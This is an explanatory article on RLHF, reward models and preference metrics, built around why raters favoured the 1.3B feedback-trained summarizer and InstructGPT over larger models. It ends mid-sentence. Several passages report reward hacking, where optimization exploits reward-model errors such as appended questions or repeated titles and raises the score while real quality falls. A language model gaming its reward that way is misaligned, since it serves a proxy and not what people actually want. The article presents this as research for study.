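# Why raters preferred small feedback-trained language models to much larger ones, and how to judge such results

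## The kinds of model compared, and how a preference becomes a number

Language models are programs that generate text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that raters preferred the summaries of a small model trained on people's judgments to those of a conventionally trained model ten times its size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. In December 2023, a 7-billion-parameter chat model called Starling ranked above the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model there, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from LMSYS, the group that ran the site.

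In each case, raters preferred the smaller model. The first two results come from OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT.

### Parameters, and the case for size

A model's parameters are the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts, and its size is how many it has. "1.3B" means 1.3 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3 as a family of eight models, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. The 1.3B model has 24 layers and the largest has 96. Larger models cost more to run because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes. A model a hundred times larger therefore needs around a hundred times the computing for an answer of the same length.

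The reason to pay for it was a regularity that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured. They trained models of many sizes and recorded the loss, a penalty that is high when a model gave low probability to the token that really came next. With enough training data, the loss fell as a power of the number of parameters $N$:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

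The constant $N_c$ comes from the fit. Doubling the number of parameters, $N$, multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Going from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, a factor of about 135, would multiply the loss by about 0.69, if the law holds that far beyond the largest model used to fit it, which had 1.5 billion. Brown and colleagues later found that performance rose fairly smoothly with size on most of the tasks they tried.

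The law assumes enough training data. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that with too little data, extra parameters stay undertrained, so a big model can fail to benefit from its full size. For comparisons judged by people, though, the difference between loss and usefulness matters more. Loss measures how well a model predicts existing text, while the raters were judging whether an answer did what somebody had asked.

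### One instruction, three kinds of training

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, includes the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences."

A base model is trained only to predict the next token of text, much of it from the web. For such a model, the request is the opening of a document to be continued plausibly. A line like this one might well come from a list of exercises, and GPT-3 continued it with requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a child. That is a sensible continuation by the only standard the training applied, even though it fails to answer the request. OpenAI picked the sample, so it illustrates this type of failure but doesn't show how often it happens.

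Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on examples of good responses. People write responses to thousands of requests, such as a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and training raises the probability that the model gives to those responses, token by token. The objective is still to predict text, but the text is better. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that this objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as a different choice of synonym. It also pushes the model to give some probability to every demonstration, including the careless ones.

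A feedback-trained model learns from people's choices between outputs. For example, a version of the model writes several explanations of the moon landing, people pick the ones they prefer, and training makes the preferred sort more likely and the rejected sort less likely. The data therefore include information about what to avoid. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic, another AI company, compared this approach with imitation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Models trained on comparisons were much better at identifying the superior output when quality lay on a scale, as it does for summaries. They had little advantage on pass-or-fail questions, such as whether a piece of code works. The experiment tested whether models could recognize a good output, not whether they could write one.

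### The three steps of RLHF

Both OpenAI results used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF begins with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations, which produces a model that already attempts the task.

The second step is a reward model. The SFT model writes two or more outputs for the same prompt, and raters choose between them. Researchers then take a copy of the SFT model, fit it with a final layer that outputs a single number, and train it so that the preferred output gets the higher number. For one pair of outputs at a time, the training loss is

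$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the output the rater preferred, and $y_l$ the one that lost. $D$ is the collection of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives output $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the two scores are equal, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred output leads by 2, the reward model gives the rater's choice a probability of 88%, and the loss drops to 0.13. If the preferred output trails by 2, the loss is 2.13.

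Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine outputs per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and averaged the loss over those pairs. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. An answer's truth affects the loss only so far as raters noticed a falsehood and ranked the answer lower for it.

In the third step the language model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the language model toward outputs with higher scores. Without some restraint this would drive the model toward whatever odd text scores highest, including text unlike anything that the raters ever compared. So the reward carries a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model:

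$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\phi$, gives to output $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the SFT model, which stays fixed. Where the two agree, the fraction is 1 and the penalty is zero. If the new model has become ten times as likely to write $y$, the penalty is about $2.3\beta$. The researchers choose $\beta$, and a larger value penalizes drift more heavily. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to discourage the model from settling on a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Ouyang's team also trained a variant, PPO-ptx, that mixes ordinary pretraining text into the training to limit the loss of other abilities.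 InstructGPT normally refers to that variant.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that when a model maximizes this penalized reward, the reward itself equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of that same fraction, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces $r_\theta$ in the reward-model loss with the scaled logarithm and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

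All of this takes little computing next to pretraining. Ouyang's team reported that training the 175B PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work for a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second), against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. OpenAI suggested that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. It inferred this from the small share of computing and data, which is indirect evidence, but the moon-landing example fits, since web text is full of accounts of the landing and GPT-3 failed by not treating the request as a request. If the inference is right, much of a large base model's ability may go unused, and a small model that uses most of its own can overtake it.

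### Votes, marks and arena points

The simplest measure of preference is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer a model's output to that of a stated baseline. The win rate depends on the baseline. Stiennon's team used summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, while Ouyang's team mostly used outputs from the 175B SFT model. A common baseline lets researchers rank two models without comparing them directly. The win rate doesn't measure how much better raters find an output, so a model whose answers they always find very slightly better has a win rate of 100%.

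A Likert score rates one output on a fixed scale. Both OpenAI teams used a scale of 1 to 7 for overall quality, and Stiennon's team also collected separate scores for coverage, accuracy and coherence. Scores can show that both answers are poor, which a choice between them cannot. But they depend on raters using the scale in the same way. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses pairwise votes because a consistent grading standard is hard to set across so many users.

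An arena has dozens of models and needs a single ranking from many overlapping pairs. Its operators get one from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model $i$ a strength $\xi_i$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_i - \xi_j)}}$$

This is the same $\sigma$ formula that a reward model applies to single outputs, but an arena applies it to whole models. The arena's operators choose the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, and LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. The formula can also estimate how two models would compare if they share only a common opponent. If model A beats a reference text 60% of the time and model B beats it 40% of the time, A should beat B about 69% of the time, though nobody has compared them. This estimate assumes that one number is enough to describe each model's strength, so it can be wrong if, say, A is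 better at code and B at verse.

Arenas publish the strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, where players have Elo ratings. The arena's code, which *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces, uses base 10, a scale of 400 and a starting value of 1000. For two models with ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

For a 10-point lead, $10^{-10/400}$ is 0.944, and 1 divided by 1.944 is 0.514, so raters should prefer the higher-rated model about 51.4% of the time, barely above chance. A 100-point lead implies a win rate of 64%, and a 400-point lead implies 91%. Starling led the Llama 2 model by 14 points, which implies 52%. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) calculated that one unit of the reward-model score used in training corresponds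 to about 174 of these points, or a win rate of 73%.

At first the arena updated its ratings after every vote, as in chess. LMSYS switched to the Bradley-Terry model in December 2023 because a released model, unlike a chess player, does not normally get better or worse between games. LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, still uses Bradley-Terry to compute its leaderboards.

### The alignment tax

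Training a model to behave as people want can make it worse at other things, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Askell and colleagues used "tax" for the case where an aligned model is weaker than the raw one, and "bonus" for the reverse. Ouyang's team worried that developers may decide against alignment if it reduces performance too much.

Raters preferred a 1.3B-parameter model with feedback training to a 175B-parameter model without it, so the feedback seems to have helped more than making the model over 100 times larger did. Ouyang and colleagues drew this conclusion about helpfulness to users, at least for the requests that OpenAI's customers send. Others have generalized the idea into a "negative alignment tax", meaning that aligning a model improves its performance instead of reducing it. One commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post on the forum LessWrong,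 agreed that RLHF can improve both alignment and performance, but specified performance "by the metric of what people prefer".

That restriction weakens the argument considerably. The tax is a loss on tasks other than the one the training aimed at, and the raters were judging the one it aimed at, so a model can win over raters and still get worse at other tasks. Raters preferred the PPO models from Ouyang's team to GPT-3, but those models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. In the Anthropic experiments of Bai and colleagues, the effect depended on model size. RLHF lowered the scores of small models on standard tests, but raised those of the 13B and 52B models when the tests came without worked examples. That pattern suggests a 1.3B model would show a tax, however much raters like its answers.

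## A 1.3B summarizer preferred to a supervised one ten times its size

Reddit users often end a long post with a sentence or two headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), so the site holds millions of texts summarized by the people who wrote them. Stiennon and colleagues trained supervised models to imitate these summaries. Their feedback-trained models started the same way, then went through the reward-model and PPO steps, using the choices of paid raters. Even the largest supervised model had therefore been trained for this exact task, unlike the original GPT-3 in the later InstructGPT comparison.

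### The posts and the raters

The team started from about 3 million posts. They removed duplicates, posts longer than 512 tokens, and posts from forums that a general reader might not understand. They then kept only posts whose summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, roughly 20 to 35 words, so that differences in length would matter less. That left 123,169 posts, and they held back about 5% from training. About two thirds of the 123,169 posts concern relationships, and 54% come from one forum, r/relationships.

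In an earlier project, some of the same researchers had ended up with summaries that raters scored highly but the researchers thought fairly poor. This time they supervised the raters closely. They hired people through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, paid them by the hour, and gave them paid training that showed which summary the researchers would have chosen and why. They kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers dismissed the weakest performers during the project.

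For each comparison, a rater first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would miss. The rater then read the post and marked a 9-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. Raters judged how faithfully each summary conveyed the post to someone who would never read it. Under the written instructions, capturing the essence of the post mattered most, followed by clarity and accuracy, with less weight on brevity and style.

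The published dataset has 64,832 of these comparisons, most of them judged by one person. On the comparisons behind the main result, raters agreed with the researchers, and with each other, about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On one set of comparisons, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, while the raters agreed with them 77% of the time, so careless work doesn't explain much of the disagreement. Taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually preferred to pay for more comparisons instead.

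One hard case in the paper is a post by someone who dreads shopping for a wedding dress without a mother there. Summary A says the writer has doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. Summary B says only that the writer expects to cry and offend the future mother-in-law. The researchers considered A inaccurate, because the post never expresses doubts about trying on dresses, and B accurate but too narrow. Four raters chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this case to illustrate the trade-off between accuracy and coverage, so it is weak evidence of how often raters split this way. It does show that a single vote combines the two qualities, and that a summary with an error can win.

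### 61% against 43%

Raters preferred the 1.3B feedback-trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for the 13B supervised model. The 6.7B feedback-trained model reached roughly 70%, so size still helped among models with the same kind of training.

Because the 1.3B and 13B models faced the same opponent, Bradley-Terry gives an estimate of a direct match between them. It divides the odds from one win rate by the odds from the other:

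$$\frac{0.61}{0.39} = 1.564, \qquad \frac{0.43}{0.57} = 0.754, \qquad \frac{1.564}{0.754} \approx 2.07$$

Odds of 2.07 to 1 correspond to a probability of 2.07/3.07, or about 67%. On the scale that chatbot arenas use, that is a lead of about 127 points. The 67% is an inference from the two published win rates, not a measurement by Stiennon's team.

That estimate could be somewhat too low. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes to test how well results against shared opponents predict direct contests. The predictions worked well for unrelated models, but direct contests between models from the same family were more lopsided than predicted. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while the shared opponents implied 60.3%. This may be because closely related models differ in few respects, so voters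 judge them on those few and agree more often about which is better.

Between two sizes of the same model generation, the log odds were about 1.26 times what Bradley-Terry predicted. If that held for OpenAI's summarizers, 67% would become about 71%. But OpenAI's two models differ in training as well as size, so they may be less alike than two sizes of Llama. Bakshi and colleagues also reanalyzed the comparisons that Stiennon's team released and found a multiplier of 1.17 between two summaries from the same model. The effect did not appear in the training portion of the data alone, and they consider the matter unresolved. If the correction does apply, it would increase the small model's lead.

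The feedback-trained models also scored higher on all four of the 1-to-7 quality scales, most clearly on coverage. The 6.7B feedback-trained model earned a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit users. So raters often thought its summaries were good in themselves, as well as better than the alternatives.

### How much of the lead is length

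The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users did, close to the maximum permitted length. Raters tended to favor longer summaries, so a model could gain votes just by writing more.

To estimate how much this mattered, the team fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices. It predicts which summary wins from two things, the models that wrote the summaries and the ratio of their lengths. In symbols, for a summary from model $A$ with length $\ell_A$ and one from model $B$ with length $\ell_B$,

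$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ preferred})}{P(B \text{ preferred})} = a_A - a_B + \gamma \log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}$$

The numbers $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the strengths of the two models, as in Bradley-Terry, and $\gamma$ measures how much raters favor extra length. Once the regression has estimated all three, setting the lengths equal makes the last term zero, and the remaining terms predict the vote between summaries of the same length. Arena operators later used the same method to control for style.

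Length accounted for about a third of the gap between the 6.7B feedback-trained model and the 6.7B supervised model. Controlling for length lowered the feedback-trained model's win rate against the Reddit users by about 5 points, to around 65%. When the researchers grouped summaries by length, this model stayed ahead of the supervised one in every group. If length mattered as much between the 1.3B and 13B models, the inferred 67% would drop to about 62%.

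It isn't obvious that all of this should be subtracted. A longer summary can include more of the story, and the feedback-trained models gained most in coverage. A reader who wants as much information as fits in 48 tokens is right to prefer the longer text.

The reward model, however, favored length more than people did. The team asked raters to edit summaries to improve them, then had other raters compare the edited versions with the originals. When the edit made a summary longer, people preferred the new version about 89% of the time, and the 6.7B reward model scored it higher at about the same rate. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the new version about three quarters of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only about two thirds of the time. Training against this reward model would make summaries somewhat longer than the raters' judgments justify.

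### What the larger model had to learn from

The most serious caveat is that only the smaller model benefited from raters' work. The 13B model learned from summaries that Reddit users had written quickly and for free. The 1.3B feedback-trained model learned from the same summaries and from tens of thousands of judgments by trained raters, who spent thousands of hours on them. In an appendix on their choice of baselines, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that a fair comparison would have required raters to spend a similar amount of time writing high-quality summaries, and a supervised model trained on those. They didn't do it because of the cost.

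This changes what the 61% and 43% can support. A supervised model that imitated its examples perfectly would match the Reddit users, and so win half the time. Imitation can do a little better than its examples if the model always picks its most probable next token, which avoids some of the odd choices that individual writers make, and the team did generate summaries this way. But extra parameters mostly help such a model to imitate Reddit users more closely. The 13B model's 43% is not far from what a good imitation would score, and it doesn't tell us how a 13B model would do with better examples to imitate. (The supervised models also had a small technical handicap. The team trained them at lower numerical precision, and estimated the effect as equivalent to a difference in model size of less than 20%.)

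The same money would have bought a substantial set of good demonstrations, though a much smaller one than the 123,169 free ones. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) paid freelance writers $4 per article to summarize news, and estimated that each summary took 12 to 15 minutes. At that pace, a thousand hours of work produces 4,000 to 5,000 summaries. Reddit posts of under 512 tokens may well be faster to summarize.

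Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, came closer to running the missing experiment. For fixed totals from 100 to 20,000 training examples, they varied the split between demonstrations and comparisons. For summarization, they took demonstrations from the Reddit dataset and comparisons from the data Stiennon's team released, and trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with DPO instead of PPO. Demonstrations alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples, but with more, the best mixtures were mostly comparisons. Training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

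That result favors comparisons and suggests that the advantage of feedback in 2020 did not come only from having more data. But Raghavendra and colleagues counted a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive in this part of their study, and their demonstrations were still the Reddit users' own summaries, so they equalized the quantity of data but not its quality.

In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) tried improving the demonstrations instead. They had 13 models summarize 14,000 documents and scored the summaries with the 70B chat version of Llama 3. They then trained the 8B version in several ways and averaged four automatic scores: faithfulness to the document, completeness, conciseness and how much of the wording was new. Before this training, the 8B model scored 0.648. Training it to imitate the human summaries that came with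 the documents lowered the score to 0.613. Training it to imitate the best-scoring summary of each document raised the score only to 0.651, while DPO on pairs of better and worse summaries raised it to 0.723.

Imitating better demonstrations therefore helped much more than imitating the existing human ones, and training on comparisons helped much more again. The budgets were again unequal, because DPO used 92,000 pairs and imitation used one summary per document. The evaluator was also built on the same kind of 70B model that had supplied the feedback, although Song and colleagues found the same overall pattern with GPT-4o. Nobody in these studies paid skilled people to write summaries for as many hours as the 2020 raters spent comparing them.

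### News articles, and a reward pushed too far

Two thirds of the posts were about relationships, so the models might have learned little beyond how to summarize that kind of post. Stiennon's team therefore tested them on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail without further training. Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 because their lengths differed too much for direct comparisons to be fair.

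| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Overall quality (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised on Reddit | 138 | 4.26 |
| 6.7B supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B base model, shown example summaries | 142 | 4.60 |
| 1.3B feedback-trained on Reddit | 166 | 4.86 |
| 6.7B feedback-trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written highlights from the news sites | 314 | 5.54 |
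| T5, an 11B Google model fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The 1.3B feedback-trained model again did better than models five times its size on news articles, which its raters had never judged, so what it learned applied beyond Reddit posts. The 6.7B version nearly matched a model of the same size trained on news summaries, though its own summaries were little more than half as long.

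The bottom row shows that copying out the first three sentences of an article beat every model and the human-written highlights. Length explains much of this, but when the team adjusted the copied sentences to the length of the human highlights, they still scored 5.68 against 5.54. The researchers then read 143 of these judgments and found 20 in which raters had put the opening sentences ahead by 3 points or more. Thirteen of those 20 highlights left out a key point, often because their writers assumed that readers had seen the headline, and ten contained information that was not in the article. A human reference can be easy to beat, so it is worth checking its quality before concluding that a model writes better than people.

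To test how far they could push the training, the team also trained a series of models against an earlier version of the reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for drifting away from the supervised model. Raters then compared these models' summaries with the ones Reddit users had written. The summaries improved at first, but with more optimization, raters liked them less even as the reward model predicted that people would like them more.

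Errors in the reward models help explain this decline. People use the forum r/tifu to tell embarrassing stories, not to ask for advice. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries from this forum, the 1.3B reward model scored the spoiled version higher about 66% of the time, probably because it was trained on many relationship posts that do end in such a question. The 6.7B reward model did so only a quarter of the time, but in a different test it scored a post's title repeated twice above the title given once in 42% of cases. Enough optimization will exploit errors like these. The 61% is good evidence, much stronger than a high reward score alone, because it comes from new votes by people on the finished model's summaries.

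Older automatic measures would not have shown the improvement. ROUGE, long the standard measure in this field, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference, and it rated the feedback-trained models slightly below the supervised ones. It agreed with raters on about 57% of pairs of summaries from supervised models, but on only about 50% of pairs from feedback-trained models, which is no better than chance.

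### Later tests of training against size

Zhang's team found an even larger reversal in 2023. They took 200 news articles and had three raters from Amazon's Mechanical Turk judge each summary for faithfulness (yes or no), coherence and relevance. Their ten models included the original GPT-3 in several sizes and OpenAI's "instruct" versions. The smallest of these has an estimated 350 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the largest GPT-3. On the articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, these two models scored as follows:

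| Model and prompt | Faithful | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M instruct model, no examples | 88% | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| 175B GPT-3, no examples | 76% | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| 350M instruct model, five examples | 84% | 3.84 | 4.07 |
| 175B GPT-3, five examples | 99% | 3.95 | 4.34 |

When both models were given only an instruction, the small model won easily. GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction. In one case it wrote a passable paragraph about an expensive handbag and then added the question "What is the main idea of the article?" Including five sample summaries in the prompt mostly fixed this. GPT-3 then beat the small model, given the same examples, on coherence, relevance and faithfulness, and on BBC articles, the other half of the test, it led by more than a point on coherence. The small model did better without examples, but even against those results, GPT-3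 with examples was level on coherence and relevance and clearly ahead on faithfulness.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning, and not size, was the key to summarizing without examples. The qualifier "without examples" matters because a better prompt could give the large model much of what the small one had gained from its training. The effect of human feedback also can't be separated from that of other kinds of instruction training in this study, because OpenAI had not published exactly how it trained the models it sold. The researchers inferred sizes and methods from the models' names, and some of the training may have been ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

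The researchers also confirmed the problem with reference summaries, as raters scored the datasets' own "human" summaries below the output of most of the models. When they compared the best OpenAI model with the freelancers they had paid, raters were evenly split overall, but individual raters had consistent and different preferences, and agreement between them was barely above chance. Beating summaries from Reddit users or website highlights is weak evidence of how a model compares with a writer who is trying to do the job well. That comparison remains an open question for much newer models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that human summaries kept an advantage over the average of five language models. When it replaced the public reference summaries, which the models might have seen in training, with new, controlled human ones, the gap was larger than in its main evaluation.

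Small models have meanwhile improved at summarization, with or without special feedback training. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 general-purpose models of under 4 billion parameters on 2,000 articles. On recent BBC news, the 3B instruct version of Llama 3.2 scored 74.95 on BertScore, which measures how close a summary is in meaning to a reference, while the 70B instruct version of Llama 3 scored 76.06. An automatic fact checker passed about 96% of the summaries from each. The effect of instruction tuning varied a lot. It raised the 3B Llama's average BertScore from 64.31 to 74.41 but left the 1.5B version of Alibaba's Qwen2 unchanged at about 71.4.

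This is weaker evidence about what people prefer than the 2020 experiment. The references were summaries by 70B-class models, so a summary scores higher if it resembles a large model's writing. Xu and colleagues asked six people to score summaries of 20 articles, and their ranking matched BertScore's, but that check covered only small models. Still, the near tie suggests that short news summaries have become too easy to reveal much about the effect of model size.

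The closest successor to the original result is the 8B model that Song's team trained with DPO. Its feedback came from a language model, the 70B Llama 3 chat model, instead of from people, but people did judge the outcome. For 70 documents from seven sources, including news, medical papers, interviews and meetings, three raters per task checked whether each sentence was faithful to the document and which key facts the summary covered. The 8B model beat the very model that had supplied its feedback:

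| Model | Faithful sentences | Key facts covered | Sentences that convey a key fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Llama 3 chat model | 90.2% | 63.6% | 78.4% |
| 8B after DPO | 98.0% | 69.7% | 95.9% |
| 70B Llama 3 chat model | 95.3% | 65.9% | 79.2% |

Raters checked facts rather than simply choosing a favorite, so a preference for length or polish is less likely to have skewed this result. But most of the lead is in conciseness, the last column. The smaller model was trained on feedback scores for exactly these three properties, while the 70B model had only general training as a chat assistant.

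DPO improved the summaries most when the 70B model checked them sentence by sentence and fact by fact. When the researchers instead used a single overall score from the 8B model itself, DPO lowered faithfulness to 86.8%.

Song's team also gave the 70B model the same training. Its average score on the automatic versions of the three measures rose from 0.671 to 0.779, above the trained 8B model's 0.735. As with the 1.3B and 6.7B summarizers in 2020, the larger model did better when both were trained on the same feedback.

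## The 1.3B InstructGPT model against the 175B GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues compared a 1.3B model, trained on demonstrations and rankings, with the original 175B GPT-3, which, unlike the 13B summarizer, was a base model. The models responded to requests from OpenAI's customers, such as writing advertisements and short stories, listing ideas, and answering questions about a document.

### The training data

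Most of the prompts came from customers using the Playground, a web page for trying OpenAI's models, to write to an early InstructGPT that had learned only from demonstrations. The team needed instructions to train that early model, but GPT-3's users seldom wrote them, so the team's roughly 40 contractors wrote the first ones. The team removed near-duplicates and accepted no more than about 200 prompts from any one organization. It also split the prompts by customer, so the test prompts came only from customers whose prompts weren't used in training.

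| Training step | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers | Total | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written demonstration |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The team chose rankings to collect comparisons faster. Each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairs, so 33,207 prompts yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before subtracting the ties that the team dropped. The 2020 summarization dataset had about 65,000 pairs.

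Each output in a ranking appears in several pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. Keeping every pair from one prompt in the same training step solved this and reduced computation, because the reward model had to process each output only once. Most of the ranked outputs came from SFT models and some from PPO models.

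### What PPO-ptx maximizes

For the PPO-ptx models, the reinforcement learning step maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(x)\right]$$

The first average is over customers' prompts $x$ and the outputs $y$ that the model in training writes for them. The reward model gives each output a score $r_\theta(x,y)$, which the team shifted so that the contractors' demonstrations average zero. A positive score therefore means that the reward model rates the output above the average demonstration.

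The term with $\beta$ penalizes the new model for drifting away from the SFT model. The team set $\beta$ to 0.02, which is lenient. One extra point of reward means a 73% chance that raters prefer the output, and the logarithm has to reach 50 before the penalty cancels that point. In a 50-token answer, the new model could make every token 2.7 times as likely as the SFT model does and lose only one point. The penalty still mattered, since raters gave poor scores to models trained with $\beta$ at 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

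The last term rewards the model for giving high probability to passages from GPT-3's pretraining text. This is the pretraining objective itself and doesn't involve raters. The weight $\gamma$ is 27.8 for PPO-ptx and zero for plain PPO. The team added this term to limit the alignment tax. On the 1.3B model, a $\gamma$ of 20 or more recovered the performance lost on two reading tests, while raising $\beta$ to a hundred times its usual value did not. Raters' scores hardly changed with $\gamma$.

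Each model went through 256,000 rounds of writing an output and receiving a score, or about eight for every prompt.

### A 6B reward model for a 1.3B model

Ouyang's team trained a single reward model, with 6 billion parameters, and used it for the 1.3B, 6B and 175B models. Training a 175B reward model was less stable and would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed, and in early trials the 6B version led to equally strong models. PPO also uses a value function, a network that estimates how much reward an unfinished output will earn, which had 6 billion parameters too.

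The 1.3B model therefore learned from the scores of a network almost five times its size, while the 175B model learned from one 29 times smaller. The claim that InstructGPT won with "100x fewer parameters" is based only on the size of the finished model. That is the right measure for the cost of running it, but it leaves out two larger networks used in training.

Later experiments suggest that small models gain more from this arrangement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked in the InstructGPT setting but replaced the human raters with Ouyang's 6B reward model, which they treated as the true standard. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them, and optimized language models against those smaller models. They could then track both the smaller model's score, which the training directly raised,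 and the 6B model's "gold" score, which it was supposed to raise.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far training has moved the model. It is the square root of the average log ratio between the trained model and its starting point, the same ratio that $\beta$ multiplies in the PPO objective. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. The derivative is zero at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the gold score peaks. Further training lowers the gold score even as the trained-for score keeps rising. With larger reward models, $a$ stayed almost the same and $b$ fell, so the peak came later and was higher.

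Gao and colleagues also compared a 1.2B language model with a 6B one, using the same reward model for both. The 6B model had the better gold score overall but improved less from its start to its peak. Both peaked at about the same distance from their starting points, and the reward model overestimated both by about the same amount. The larger model thus had less to gain from the feedback but was no more prone to exploit errors in the reward model. They tested only two sizes and left out the drift penalty. Their gold standard was also itself a model, so it would not have revealed any mistakes it shared with the smaller reward models.

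A wider range of sizes gave a similar result. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained language models of 9B, 32B and 200B parameters with a fixed 32B reward model. The average gain on three tests of mathematics, programming and science fell from 4.4% for the smallest model to 1.9% for the largest. These questions have correct answers, and the reward model had partly learned from correctness labels, so the result doesn't transfer directly to raters' preferences. But it fits the simple explanation that a stronger model starts with fewer faults that training with a fixed reward model can correct.

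Whether a small model benefits from a larger reward model is less certain. Hou and colleagues trained a 9B language model that initially averaged 50.7 on five tests. Its average rose to 52.3 with a 9B reward model and to 53.5 with a 32B one. But on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model gave better results, and the researchers suspected that the larger one had fitted noise in the preference data. Chat quality is closer than the five test scores to what InstructGPT's raters judged. In Ouyang's early trials, reward models larger than 6B also showed no advantage.

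The number of comparisons sets another limit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70B reward model as the gold standard and trained reward models of 0.6B to 4B on its choices. The gain in performance grew roughly as

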